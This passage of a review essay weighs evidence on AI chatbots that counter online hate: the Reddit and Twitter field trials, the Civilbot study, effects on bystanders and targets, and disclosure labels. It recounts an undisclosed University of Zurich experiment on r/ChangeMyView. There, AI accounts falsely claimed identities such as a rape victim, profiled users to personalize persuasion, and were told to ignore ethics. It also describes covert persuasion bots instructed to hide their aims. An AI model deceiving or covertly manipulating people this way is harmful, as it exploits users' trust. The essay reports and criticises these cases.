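For the second wave, Foote and colleagues made the bot more casual and told it not to discuss the removed comment. It began by asking either what makes online conversations productive or whether the participant had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of. The first invitation had mentioned the removed comment, and 20 per cent of people accepted it. The new one was only about how the person used Reddit, and 9 per cent accepted.

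The median conversation consisted of three messages from each side and took 21 minutes. Overall, 21 per cent of the conversations included some self-reflection and 21 per cent included some hostility. In the second wave, when the bot took the gentler approach, 34 per cent were reflective, compared with 12 per cent in the first, and hostility fell from 29 to 11 per cent. The invitations had attracted different people, though, so the bot's new manner may not explain all of the improvement.

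Some participants reflected on why they had been hostile. One said they had grown up believing that "if you're not pushing back, you're losing". Another said that loneliness and rejection made it easy to respond with stored-up anger. In the first wave, a participant who had just insulted someone's nationality accepted the bot's offer of advice with "Sure!!!" Not everyone seemed to regret their behavior, and one person said they enjoyed venting vitriol from the safety of a keyboard.

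The bots also kept a calm tone when people swore at them or tried to trick them, and these people often gave up. This is an advantage over human counterspeakers, who find the same treatment exhausting.

### No detectable change in behaviour

Foote and colleagues followed the participants for four weeks after the original comment was removed. They found no statistically significant difference between any chatbot and the control group on any outcome, including how much people posted. The table combines the chatbots within each wave, with 95 per cent intervals (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

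| Outcome, compared with the control group | First wave (396 people) | Second wave (497 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having another comment removed, in percentage points | −2.4 (−13.2 to +8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to +8.5) |
| Change in average toxicity, in standard deviations | −0.09 (−0.32 to +0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to +0.22) |
| Chance of suspension by Reddit, in percentage points | not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to +4.6) |

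The first wave's intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect. The second wave is more informative about toxicity. A drop of more than about 0.13 standard deviations would be hard to reconcile with its data, even though it had the better conversations. It is less informative about removed comments, because the chatbots could have prevented removals for eight people in every hundred or caused about as many.

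Settling the matter would take a much larger trial. About 58 per cent of the second wave's control group had another comment removed. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 53 per cent, a team would need about 1,550 people in each of two groups. At the second wave's acceptance rate, it would have to invite some 34,000 people. Jahani and colleagues could detect their small reduction in hate in Nigeria because they had more than 70,000 users. They also found that about three-quarters of the reduction persisted over the following four months.

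The people who accepted the invitation were probably not typical of those who post toxic comments. The team assigned them to groups after they had agreed, so the comparison between groups is fair, but it doesn't show how a conversation would affect the 88 per cent who didn't accept. People in the control group had also had a comment removed, received the invitation and agreed to discuss their behaviour. If any of those steps made people reconsider their behaviour, it did so in both groups, so the experiment measured only what the conversation added.

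The analysis counted everyone assigned to a chatbot, including people who never answered its first question. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes any effect on those who did talk.

Foote and colleagues suggest that the participants who had good conversations may rarely have posted toxic comments anyway, which would leave little to improve. Users who had been more toxic beforehand did tend to have more hostile conversations, but the paper overstates this tendency. It reports that the probability of hostility rises by 0.8 between fairly mild and fairly toxic users. The coefficient in its table implies a rise of only about 0.3, even between the lowest and highest possible toxicity scores.

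The high rate of further removals also counts against this explanation. In both waves, more than half of the control group had another comment removed from the same community within a month, so most of them had not slipped just once. However, moderators remove comments for many reasons besides toxicity, and the participants who reflected may have differed from the rest. In the first wave, those who reflected were more likely than the others to have another comment removed, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

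### Why the laboratory results did not carry over

Laboratory experiments, such as the one by Rabb and colleagues on antisemitic conspiracy theories, had given good reason to expect more from the two field experiments. The field experiments differ from the laboratory work and from each other in so many ways that a single explanation is unlikely to account for both results.

On Twitter, the replies were public and unrequested, and they were not disclosed as AI-written. Each sender got only one, and many may never have read it. On Reddit, the conversations were private, participants had agreed to them, and the bots identified themselves as bots. Inattention may well explain the Twitter result, but it is less likely to explain the Reddit result, since many people there wrote long and thoughtful answers.

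Disclosure doesn't explain much either. If senders on Twitter reacted badly because they felt deceived, disclosing the bot on Reddit should have helped. It may have improved the conversations, but it did not detectably change behaviour. The two settings differ too much to rule deception out, because people on Reddit had agreed to talk to a bot, while the Twitter bot interrupted people under a false name.

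The Twitter replies also lacked evidence, which had mattered most in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. The researchers in the Twitter experiment asked the AI for empathy or a warning rather than evidence, and their instructions left room for only two or three short sentences. One tweet claimed that Muslims never support Christians unless a scholar tells them to. A reply could have contradicted this factual claim with an example, but the AI answered that it was unfair to generalize and that people should build bridges.

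The most convincing explanation for the Reddit result is that the participants did not need persuading. Many already described their comments as toxic and said they knew it was wrong, or that they didn't care. The conspiracy experiments succeeded if people accepted that a claim was less likely to be true. For someone who insults people when angry, agreeing with good advice is much easier than behaving differently the next time they get angry, possibly weeks later and without the bot.

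Some participants may also have expressed regret to please the researchers. Foote and colleagues did not survey anyone's attitudes, so they can't tell whether people were insincere or meant what they said and then returned to old habits. Either way, the difference between the transcripts and the later comments is a reason to doubt any study that treats a polite or apologetic answer as a success.

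An obvious limitation is that the models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A newer model might write a less preachy reply to a tweet, which could matter if the tone of the AI's warnings was the problem. It is less clear what a newer model would change on Reddit, where the old ones already held good conversations with many people and the difficulty was keeping a resolution afterwards. Foote and colleagues suggest sending follow-up messages, asking participants to commit to a change, or letting people who take part in good faith reverse a ban. These ideas would help with that difficulty, while a more eloquent chatbot might not.

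As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with a newer model. A Polish team also posted AI replies to real hateful tweets, but measured readers' reactions rather than the senders' later behavior. The most useful addition to the Twitter experiment would be a group that received tailored replies written by people, which would separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of machine authorship.

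Field experiments have also not yet tested the arrangement many practitioners prefer, in which a person writes a reply with AI help and then sends it. bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech*, an expert study from a German research institute, recommends such help particularly for people who are unsure how to respond. This arrangement might avoid some of the AI's stranger warnings. The sender of the hateful post would also hear from a real person, possibly one with the kind of standing that mattered in Munger's experiment.

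## Bystanders and targets: effects on those who read the exchange

A reply that does not persuade the sender may still help others who read it. Bär and colleagues judged their AI replies on Twitter only by what the senders did next, which many counterspeakers would call the wrong test. But the evidence on readers is thin, and none of it shows that AI replies change readers' minds. One field experiment suggests that a bot's replies slightly reduced how often readers liked hostile tweets. In a smaller laboratory study, readers found a bot fairly credible but its arguments shallow.

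### The case for writing to bystanders

Bystanders greatly outnumber senders. *Tackling hate speech online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025) reports a survey of 246 adults in the United Kingdom, of whom 213 said they had witnessed online hate speech and 8 admitted to posting it. Some senders probably did not admit it, but even several times as many senders would be a small minority. Most bystanders are also less committed than the sender.

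The rest of the argument is about norms, meaning people's sense of what others do and approve of. A newcomer to a local news page can learn what its readers tolerate only by watching how they treat each other. If a comment that immigrants never bother to learn the language has stood all day without an objection, the newcomer may conclude that most readers agree with it or don't mind. Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem (2021) likewise warn in *I'll be there for you?* that silence can make hate seem acceptable.

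Research reviewed in *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate* (Cypris, 2024) found that people who had seen others post hate against refugees or sexual minorities were more likely to write negative comments about those groups themselves. People who often see such language also come to regard it as less harmful.

This reasoning seems to favour machines, since only a machine could answer enough comments to change what readers usually see. But a norm depends on what other people think, so a bot's disapproval may not count. Replies can also do harm. Platforms may show a comment to more people when it draws replies, and a bystander who sees that someone has already objected may decide that no more help is needed.

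### Likes under Polish tweets

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, tested AI replies on real Twitter users. For almost four weeks from late August 2023, their software searched for new Polish tweets that dehumanized Ukrainian refugees or stirred up fear of them, and randomly chose which ones would get a reply. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters, using summaries of the three most relevant articles from a vetted collection of 23. The account identified itself as a bot, and people checked every reply before it was posted. The team compared 753 tweets that got a reply with 729 that got none.

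The researchers measured engagement by dividing a tweet's new likes by its new views, counted from shortly after the reply until six days later. Suppose a tweet goes from 20 likes and 600 views to 26 likes and 800 views. It has gained 6 likes from 200 views, so its engagement is 6 ÷ 200 = 0.03, or 3 likes per hundred views. Dividing by views keeps a tweet from looking more popular just because more people saw it. The measure at least records something readers did, unlike raters' guesses about how a reply would affect a conversation.

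Podolak and colleagues separated original tweets from those that were replies. They analysed each kind twice, once with tweets that had at least 10 new views and once with only those that had at least 100. The p-value is the probability of a fall at least as large as the observed one if the bot had no effect.

| Hostile tweets | Likes per 100 new views, no bot reply | Likes per 100 new views, bot reply | p-value |
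|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 new views | 3.46 | 2.66 | 0.027 |
| Original, at least 100 new views | 3.65 | 3.37 | 0.279 |
| Replies, at least 10 new views | 3.31 | 3.62 | 0.775 |
| Replies, at least 100 new views | 3.79 | 3.19 | 0.148 |

The first row is the paper's main result, a fall of 23 per cent. The other three comparisons were not statistically significant, and in one of them engagement rose.

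The simplest correction for making four comparisons multiplies each p-value by four, which turns 0.027 into about 0.11, well above the usual limit of 0.05. This correction is slightly too strict because the tweets with at least 100 new views are also in the larger groups, so the tests overlap. But the 0.027 seems to come from a test that checked only for a fall. A test that also checked for a rise, as most do, would give about 0.054 before any correction.

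The paper also gives a second p-value for the same fall, 0.003, which would remain significant after the correction. The team drew 10,000 random samples from the control tweets and counted how often a sample's average engagement was as low as that of the tweets with a bot reply. This treats the bot-reply average as exact, although it is as subject to chance as the control average. If engagement varied about equally in the two groups, allowing for chance in both averages would raise the p-value to about 0.026, almost the same as in the other test.

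The fall is also concentrated among tweets that few people saw. In the first row, half of the original tweets that got a bot reply gained 78 views or fewer. At 78 views, the difference between 3.46 and 2.66 likes per hundred views is about 0.6 of a like. Podolak and colleagues suggest that under more popular tweets, the bot's reply gets lost among the others. That is plausible, but the measure is also most erratic when views are few, because a single like on ten views counts as 10 per hundred.

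The two groups of tweets may not have been quite comparable either. In the first row, a quarter of the control tweets gained at least 59 likes and about 1,700 views, compared with 14 likes and about 600 views for those with a bot reply. The replies may have slowed the tweets' spread, but the way tweets were filtered could also explain the gap. The people checking the replies dropped tweets that the model had answered badly, while the control tweets had no replies to check. If the model did worst on a particular kind of tweet, more of that kind would have remained among the controls.

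Gennaro and colleagues also found that hateful tweets received fewer likes after human-written replies that encouraged perspective-taking, though the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both this result and the earlier one are fragile, but because they agree in direction, they are more encouraging together than either would be alone.

Even a solid fall in likes would not show that anyone had changed their mind. Likes are public, so someone who agrees with the tweet may scroll on because they don't want to be seen endorsing a post that somebody has just corrected. Fewer likes would still help by making the hateful view look less popular. Engagement can also fall without anybody holding back, if an argument under the tweet attracts people who already dislike it and who add views but no likes. Extra views probably don't explain the whole result here,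 because the median number of new views was slightly lower with a bot reply than without one.

The bot had a clearer effect on how many people answered. Original tweets with at least 10 new views drew 0.81 replies per hundred new views when the bot had answered, not counting its own replies, and 0.32 when it had not. For tweets that were themselves replies, the figures were 1.34 and 0.28. Both differences remain clearly significant after correcting for four tests. But among tweets with at least 100 new views, the increases were much smaller and could be due to chance.

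The team did not analyse the content of these replies or who wrote them. The replies may have come from bystanders who felt encouraged to object, or from senders repeating themselves, as many did in Gennaro and colleagues' experiment. Podolak and colleagues suspect that many came from the tweet's author or people already following the topic. Original tweets drew about 24 per cent more replies when the bot linked to a source than when it did not, but the links made no difference to likes. The model added links where a source fitted the tweet, so the tweet's subject may explain the extra replies.

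### Whether one objection leads to another

Jia and Schumann tested bystanders' reactions more directly by showing participants an invented Twitter thread in which one user replied to another's post with anti-Chinese abuse. Four of the five randomly assigned groups also saw a third user respond by explaining why the abuse was wrong, calling on others to step in, changing the subject or insulting the abuser. Participants then rated how likely they were to do eight things, such as reporting the abuse, comforting the victim or ignoring the thread.

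Only one of the predicted effects appeared. People who saw the change of subject were more inclined to ignore the thread, averaging 4.16 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 among those who saw no counterspeech. Jia and Schumann suggest that changing the subject may signal that the abuse isn't serious enough to need a response. But people who saw the explanation of why the abuse was wrong averaged almost as high, at 4.10. The researchers had not planned to compare this group with those who saw no counterspeech, so the result is only tentative. It is still discouraging for AI counterspeech, because what a language model usually writes is much closer to a civil explanation than to an insult or a change of subject.

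With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could detect only medium or large effects. About half of the participants had a Chinese background, so many of them were reading abuse of their own group and were not strictly bystanders.

In an earlier experiment, Leonhard and colleagues asked 304 people how they would react to hate on Facebook (listed in Dangerous Speech Project, 2021). Obermaier and colleagues cite it as evidence that people outside the attacked group are less likely to step in once somebody else has.

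Cypris argues that such experiments may underestimate counterspeech because participants see one exchange between strangers they will never meet again, and norms matter more among people who expect further contact. He therefore had 856 people in Germany visit a mock social media forum repeatedly over two weeks. Some saw counterspeech under the hateful comments and others saw only neutral replies. He recorded both what they wrote and what they said they would do.

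Cypris concludes from this and his other experiments that counterspeech emboldens bystanders to speak up. He also found that it affected what they saw as the norm and how serious they thought the hate was. These findings are encouraging for automation, since a machine can easily repeat counterspeech. However, the participants thought they were reading comments from other users, whose approval may matter more to them than a bot's.

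Readers can become more willing to object to hate speech without thinking better of the group under attack. In a master's thesis, Devitini randomly assigned 890 Italians to a control group or to counterspeech that stressed either empathy or affiliation. The messages did not significantly change participants' empathy towards migrants, openness to them or support for restrictive migration policies. With roughly 300 people in each group, the study should have detected anything but a small effect.

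### Civilbot

The most detailed study of how bystanders react to an AI's counterspeech is *Echoes of Norms*, published in March 2026. It tested Civilbot, a bot built for the study, on 52 people in China, aged 18 to 27, most of them undergraduates. The participants used a copy of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, where a label identified Civilbot as the platform's own bot. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had written the bot's replies in advance.

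Each participant picked eight questions from a list of 27 about gender, race, region or occupation. Under each question they read a few neutral answers and then a hateful one, and rated how confident they felt about countering it and how willing they were to join in. They then read Civilbot's reply, gave the same ratings again and judged the reply itself.

Each participant saw all eight combinations of sentence type, tone and appeal over the eight questions. In reply to the language-class comment, a friendly question that appeals to reason might be, "Could the waiting list for the classes mean that people do want to learn?" A sharp statement that appeals to feelings might be, "It's cruel to sneer at people who are trying to settle here."

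On five-point scales, participants gave Civilbot an average of 3.33 for credibility and 3.31 for agreement, but 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Some valued it as a sign of the community's standards. One said that among racist comments, it was reassuring to see that "normal human values still exist". Many found the arguments formulaic, shallow or irrelevant, and wanted the bot to address the reasoning behind the hateful post.

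GPT-5 is newer than the models in most counterspeech experiments, so these complaints aren't limited to older systems. But the study design may have made the replies stiffer than necessary. The researchers rejected any draft that departed from its assigned strategy, including one that asked a question and then made a suggestion, as many people would.

Participants rated replies that appealed to reason as better and more acceptable than replies that appealed to feelings. The difference in quality was clear when the tone was friendly but undetectable when it was sharp. Some thought solidarity from software was empty. "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words," said one. They were more tolerant of harshness from people, and their own replies to the hateful posts tended to be sharper than those they wanted from the bot.

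Participants were only slightly more confident and willing to join in after reading the bot's replies. The replies may not have caused even this small change, because the study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing a reply. People may have grown more confident by thinking about the post for longer. The researchers also conclude that tone influenced these ratings, but their test found no significant effect of tone (p = 0.198) or of either of the other two choices.

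The interviews suggest that the average moved so little because replies encouraged some people to speak and discouraged others. One participant, after reading a post that called Koreans stingy and arrogant, said the bot's warning against generalizing had brought to mind examples for a reply of their own. Others felt that a good reply made their own unnecessary, and were happy to "like" it and avoid a confrontation. A poor reply made one person lose confidence, because the AI knew more about the subject and had still done badly, while another person couldn't resist correcting it.

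The researchers had looked for participants who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent. When such people let the bot speak for them, little counterspeech is lost, and a like is more than they might otherwise have contributed. It would be worse if the bot also replaced people who do speak up, but the sample included neither them nor people who might have agreed with the hateful posts. The study therefore examined whether a bot can mobilize quiet opponents of hate, and it provides little evidence about whether one can persuade the undecided.

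Participants didn't want the bot to answer everything. They preferred removal for extreme abuse, and some thought that replying to a mildly prejudiced post could seem like an attack on its author. One said that only hate with a large audience needed an answer. But in the Polish experiment, the apparent fall in engagement was mostly among tweets with few views, so a bot's reply may make the least difference on the widely seen posts that this participant wanted answered.

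### What targets get from a reply

Targets tend to take other people's silence as agreement with the hate, according to *Too civil to care?*, an experiment on how bystanders react to racism, misogyny and homophobia. An objection might therefore comfort targets even if it persuades nobody.

Experiments with replies that seem to come from people give this idea only modest support. *'You Got My Back?'* (Van Houtven, Acquah and Obermaier, 2024) reports two, one on homophobic hate with 225 members of the targeted minority and one on racist hate with 194. More severe hate made participants feel a greater threat to their identity, which was linked to more hostility towards the majority, a stronger wish to avoid its members, or both. Counterspeech did little to relieve any of this, except in the experiment on racism, where a reply from a member of the majority reduced the sense of threat, but only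 when the hate was relatively mild.

Cypris is more optimistic in his review, writing that counterspeech helps victims. He cites these experiments as evidence that support from the sender's own group can improve how targets see that group. This reading is generous, because counterspeech was mostly ineffective in the experiments.

Obermaier and colleagues found a different benefit. They showed 328 Muslims in Germany an invented Facebook post about daycare centres that had stopped serving pork. Some versions included a comment attacking Muslims, and in some of these a Muslim or a non-Muslim objected to it. Participants who saw either objection were less inclined to write a hateful answer. This could spare them a nasty argument, but it doesn't show that they felt better.

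No published experiment appears to have tested whether a machine's reply comforts the people under attack. The only benefit Van Houtven and colleagues found depended on the reply coming from a member of the majority, and a bot doesn't belong to any group. A platform's official bot might still reassure targets that the platform disapproves of the hate. Some of the women who read misogynistic posts in the Civilbot study were presumably targets, but the researchers did not analyse them separately. Damo and colleagues did distinguish volunteers who belonged to the attacked groups from those who didn't, but asked them how the replies influenced senders and readers, not whether the replies comforted them.

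Whether targets want such help is just as uncertain. Many prefer to answer for themselves. Ping and colleagues found that having been a target of online hate was a key reason people wrote counterspeech often. In a related paper, *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024), Ping, Hawdon and Rho had 458 people each reply to three hateful posts. Participants generally found their replies easier to write, more satisfying and more effective when the post attacked a group they belonged to, except when the post was about gender. *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), a study conducted with an organization that specializes in responding to hate, warns that AI replies without human oversight could take away the authentic and empowering experience people get from counterspeech.

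Help with writing might be more welcome than a bot that replies for the target. Ping and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT and found it useful reported less difficulty in writing counterspeech. This is only a correlation, and may mean that confident writers are more comfortable with such tools. These studies also focus on people who write replies. Targets who are too tired or frightened to answer may be glad to have a bot do it, but researchers don't seem to have asked them.

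## Consent and disclosure: what changes when people know a machine is writing

In survey experiments, telling people that an AI wrote a message usually does little to reduce its persuasiveness, and sometimes makes them more willing to listen. Hiding the AI's role can do serious damage once people find out. The best-known case is an experiment that researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran on Reddit without telling users that an AI was writing the arguments.

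### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, people post opinions for others to challenge, and users award a "delta" to the author of a comment that makes them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers posted comments from language models there, using accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary of their results, describes the method.

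Each post randomly received one of three kinds of comment. For the first, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given only the post. For the second, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had already earned deltas. For every comment, the system wrote 16 drafts, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

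The personalized comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, comments based only on the post 17 per cent, and the fine-tuned model's comments 9 per cent. Ordinary users' comments earned one about 3 per cent of the time, so the researchers reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

That comparison between AI and human commenters is weaker than it sounds. The researchers randomized the three kinds of AI comment but did not randomize posts between AI and human commenters, and they compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever users happened to write. They also excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent, which is still more than double the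 human rate. The personalized comments also did better than 99 per cent of individual users who commented regularly, so a low human average doesn't fully explain the difference.

Guessing personal traits, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Tailoring also added very little in the 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues.

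*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments released by the forum's moderators and found that the AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43 per cent of them. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers did not test how much these false claims helped to persuade people. A bot that discloses that it is a bot can't make such claims, so the experiment may overstate how persuasive an honest bot would be.

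### The researchers' defence and the community's reply

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a statement in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They also said they had chosen a setting "where people ask for arguments against views they hold".

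Their last point is the strongest. But the forum banned undisclosed bots, so users who asked for arguments there had good reason to think that people were writing the replies. They also had not agreed to take part in research, or to let a model guess their ethnicity and politics.

A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and had often done so. The moderators objected that this team had manipulated members instead of only observing them. They also pointed to an OpenAI study that had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

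The researchers' checks did not reassure many people. According to The Decoder, one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The instructions to the models also falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent" and told the models not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The University of Zurich's ethics committee saw the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. After the moderators complained, the committee formally warned the lead researcher. The university at first defended publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal, but later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that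 the researchers were responsible.

Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish the paper, "of their own accord" according to a university statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The summary had already circulated, so other researchers can repeat its "three to six times" claim but can't check it against the full paper.

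### Consent from people who never asked for a reply

Trials of counterspeech have a harder consent problem, because the people they study did not invite anyone to argue with them. In the Twitter experiments by Hangartner, Gennaro, Bär and their colleagues, the teams used bland accounts and did not ask the people they studied for permission. Bär and colleagues told them about the study only afterwards.

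These experiments were less intrusive than the one on r/ChangeMyView in other respects, since each sender received one short reply, with no invented trauma to win sympathy. Anyone who posts a hateful tweet in public can expect strangers to object, and asking permission first would probably have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure. Explaining the experiment afterwards at least lets senders complain, but it can't undo the deception, and the explanation is unlikely to reach bystanders who read the exchange and believed the account belonged to a real person.

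Foote and colleagues took the opposite approach for their chatbot conversations on Reddit. They had the moderators' agreement and studied only users who consented to talk to a bot. Their work shows that researchers can run a field experiment with a community's cooperation. But most of the people they invited did not accept, and these may be the people counterspeakers most want to understand.

Participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues consented to the research, but nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. This compromise is harder to use on social media, where people haven't signed up for a study. On r/ChangeMyView, the nearest equivalent would have been a general announcement, agreed with the moderators, that some commenters over the next few months might be AI. The announcement would have made users more suspicious, but the r/ChangeMyView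 researchers' claim that disclosure was unfeasible doesn't explain why they couldn't have asked the moderators.

Human approval of each reply is a separate safeguard. In the Polish trial by Podolak and colleagues, reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the original tweet wasn't harmful. Without the reviewers, the bot would have publicly corrected someone who had done nothing wrong in nearly one case in five. Better writing would not have prevented this, because the mistake was choosing to reply to those tweets at all.

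Such review is only as good as the standard reviewers apply. On r/ChangeMyView, the researchers read every comment and still posted the ones from invented rape survivors, presumably because they were looking for harmful content and did not count a false identity as harm. Review also limits the volume of replies, which is part of automation's appeal. A person who must read each tweet and draft can approve many more replies in an hour than they could write, but far fewer than a model can produce.

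### What a label does to persuasion

Hiding the machine would be easier to justify if disclosure ruined the effect. Most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't.

*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala of Stanford University and Adam Duhachek of the University of Illinois Chicago. Participants all read the same message arguing against their own position on a policy, but the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People were more open to the opposing view when they thought an AI had written the message. In later experiments, they were also more willing to share the message or look for more information, and felt less animosity towards the other side.

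Tormala's explanation is that people expect a human opponent to be biased and out to win, while they see AI as well informed and without an agenda. That would help counterspeech, since senders of hateful messages tend to treat anyone who objects as an enemy. But in the experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, better replies made people more open without changing their attitudes.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments that did measure persuasion. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who took the other side. A language model wrote all the partner's messages, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as largely fixed, so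 participants may have seen little point in trying to change it.

Few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the result may not hold for someone who has just insulted immigrants in public. A sender who sees no point in arguing with a machine might also not bother to read what it wrote.

The best test of an official-looking label found almost no effect on persuasion. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chat about a policy with a persuasive bot (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The bot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

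The label gave participants little new information, though, because at least 98 per cent of every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked to a chatbot. On social media, a label on a reply from an account with a human name could tell readers something they had not guessed. Labels may also make people warier of facts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that effect, but limited consequences beyond it. A drop in perceived accuracy would matter most for replies that rely on evidence.

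### Telling people what the machine is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same label together with the bot's instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to hide its aim. The bot then moved people by 6.3 points, about half as far. Participants in this group argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the bot.

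This seems to contradict *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference when they warned people that an AI would try to change their minds. One possible reason is that the notice in the British experiment also revealed that the bot had been told to hide its purpose, and learning that someone planned to mislead you is very different from learning that they disagree with you. The experiment can't confirm this because everyone in the third group saw all the information at once.

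If that explanation is right, a counterspeech bot loses little by stating its purpose. The aim of a reply that objects to a hateful comment is already obvious, and the bot's instructions need not contain anything embarrassing.

Concealing the purpose doesn't seem to give AI much extra power to persuade either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the user mentioned it. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is close to zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. The gap doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone, because the open chatbot had a whole conversation devoted to the policy. But the result suggests that an open attempt to persuade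 can work well when people agree to hear it.

### Hidden authorship as an explanation for backfire

Bär and colleagues suggest that their AI replies did poorly because senders recognised them as machine-written and felt deceived. Cima and colleagues similarly warn that artificial-sounding replies can provoke people who feel deceived or dismissed by automated moderation.

The label experiments count against part of the suggestion, since believing that an AI wrote a message does not, by itself, seem to put people off. The effect of feeling deceived is harder to assess, because participants who learn at the start that they are dealing with AI haven't caught anyone lying. The closest evidence comes from the people who read the British bot's instruction to hide its aim. They were less persuaded, but they still moved towards the bot's position, and they were not detectably angrier than the people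 who saw only the label.

Senders could well react more strongly than survey participants if they suspect that a fake person has just told them off in front of their followers, but they may not suspect this. In the r/ChangeMyView experiment, the researchers say that users never raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, and users became angry only after the moderators' announcement. Any senders who felt deceived during the Twitter experiment must have detected the deception themselves.

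Hidden AI authorship also can't explain why the empathy replies that people wrote in advance did no better than the AI's. Deception could explain a backfire, but the evidence for one was weak, so there may be no effect to explain. Researchers could test this directly by sending identical AI replies to real senders from accounts randomly labelled as bots or left unlabelled.

The results of such a test might differ by strategy. A label could help a reply that presents facts if people regard AI as neutral and well informed, but it could hurt a reply that expresses sympathy, since some participants in the Civilbot study found sympathy from software empty.

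### AI as a writing aid

People who write counterspeech tend to worry more about whether a reply is still theirs than about whether AI persuades. Those interviewed for *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* feared that AI involvement would make replies look insincere or less credible. Many also pointed out that bots already spread hate, so automated replies would just mean bots arguing with bots.

In *CounterQuill*, Ding, Ping and colleagues (2024) asked people who had used ChatGPT whether they would use such a tool to write counterspeech. The 162 answers averaged 2.46 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). "It's not my voice. It's not my perspective," one person explained. Another would accept the help because they no longer had the energy to do it alone.

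Ping and colleagues found that people who doubted their counterspeech would achieve anything were more likely to use AI to write it. Among people who had never used such tools, those who feared retaliation were more open to trying them. Experienced users were less inclined to use AI when defending themselves, perhaps because they most wanted to use their own words then.

Ding and colleagues designed CounterQuill to keep the user's voice by having the user do more of the work. It first gives a short lesson on hate speech and counterspeech. The user then highlights which words in a hateful post refer to a group and which ones demean it, and answers two questions about the stereotype and how it might make someone feel. Those answers become the first draft. The AI offers to rephrase sentences the user selects only after this draft exists.

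Twenty people who had answered hate online tried both CounterQuill and ChatGPT. On seven-point scales, they rated their satisfaction with the finished reply at 6.47 for CounterQuill and 4.00 for ChatGPT, and their willingness to post it at 6.29 and 3.53. Both tools used GPT-3.5, so the difference came from how people worked with the model. One participant said they wouldn't have used any of ten ChatGPT replies because the replies were "too AI-like".

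Ding and colleagues think that effort creates a sense of ownership, which makes people more willing to post. That is plausible, but they did not measure ownership directly. Participants also spent about half an hour with CounterQuill and nine minutes with ChatGPT, and may have guessed which tool the researchers had built. Some ratings seem to be missing, since twenty whole-number ratings can't average 6.47. Most importantly, nobody in the study wrote without AI, so the results suggest that a guided tool is better than a plain chatbot, but not that either is better than no tool.

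The larger trial by Li and colleagues did include people who wrote alone, and compared with them, the AI tools did not make people more willing to post. Some details still fit the idea behind CounterQuill. Only one of the three tools, which took open-ended requests like an ordinary chatbot, clearly made people feel that the reply expressed their thoughts less well. People were slightly more willing to post a reply if they felt it expressed their thoughts, but whether the tone sounded like them made no detectable difference. A tool that changes someone's wording may therefore do less damage than one that supplies the opinion.

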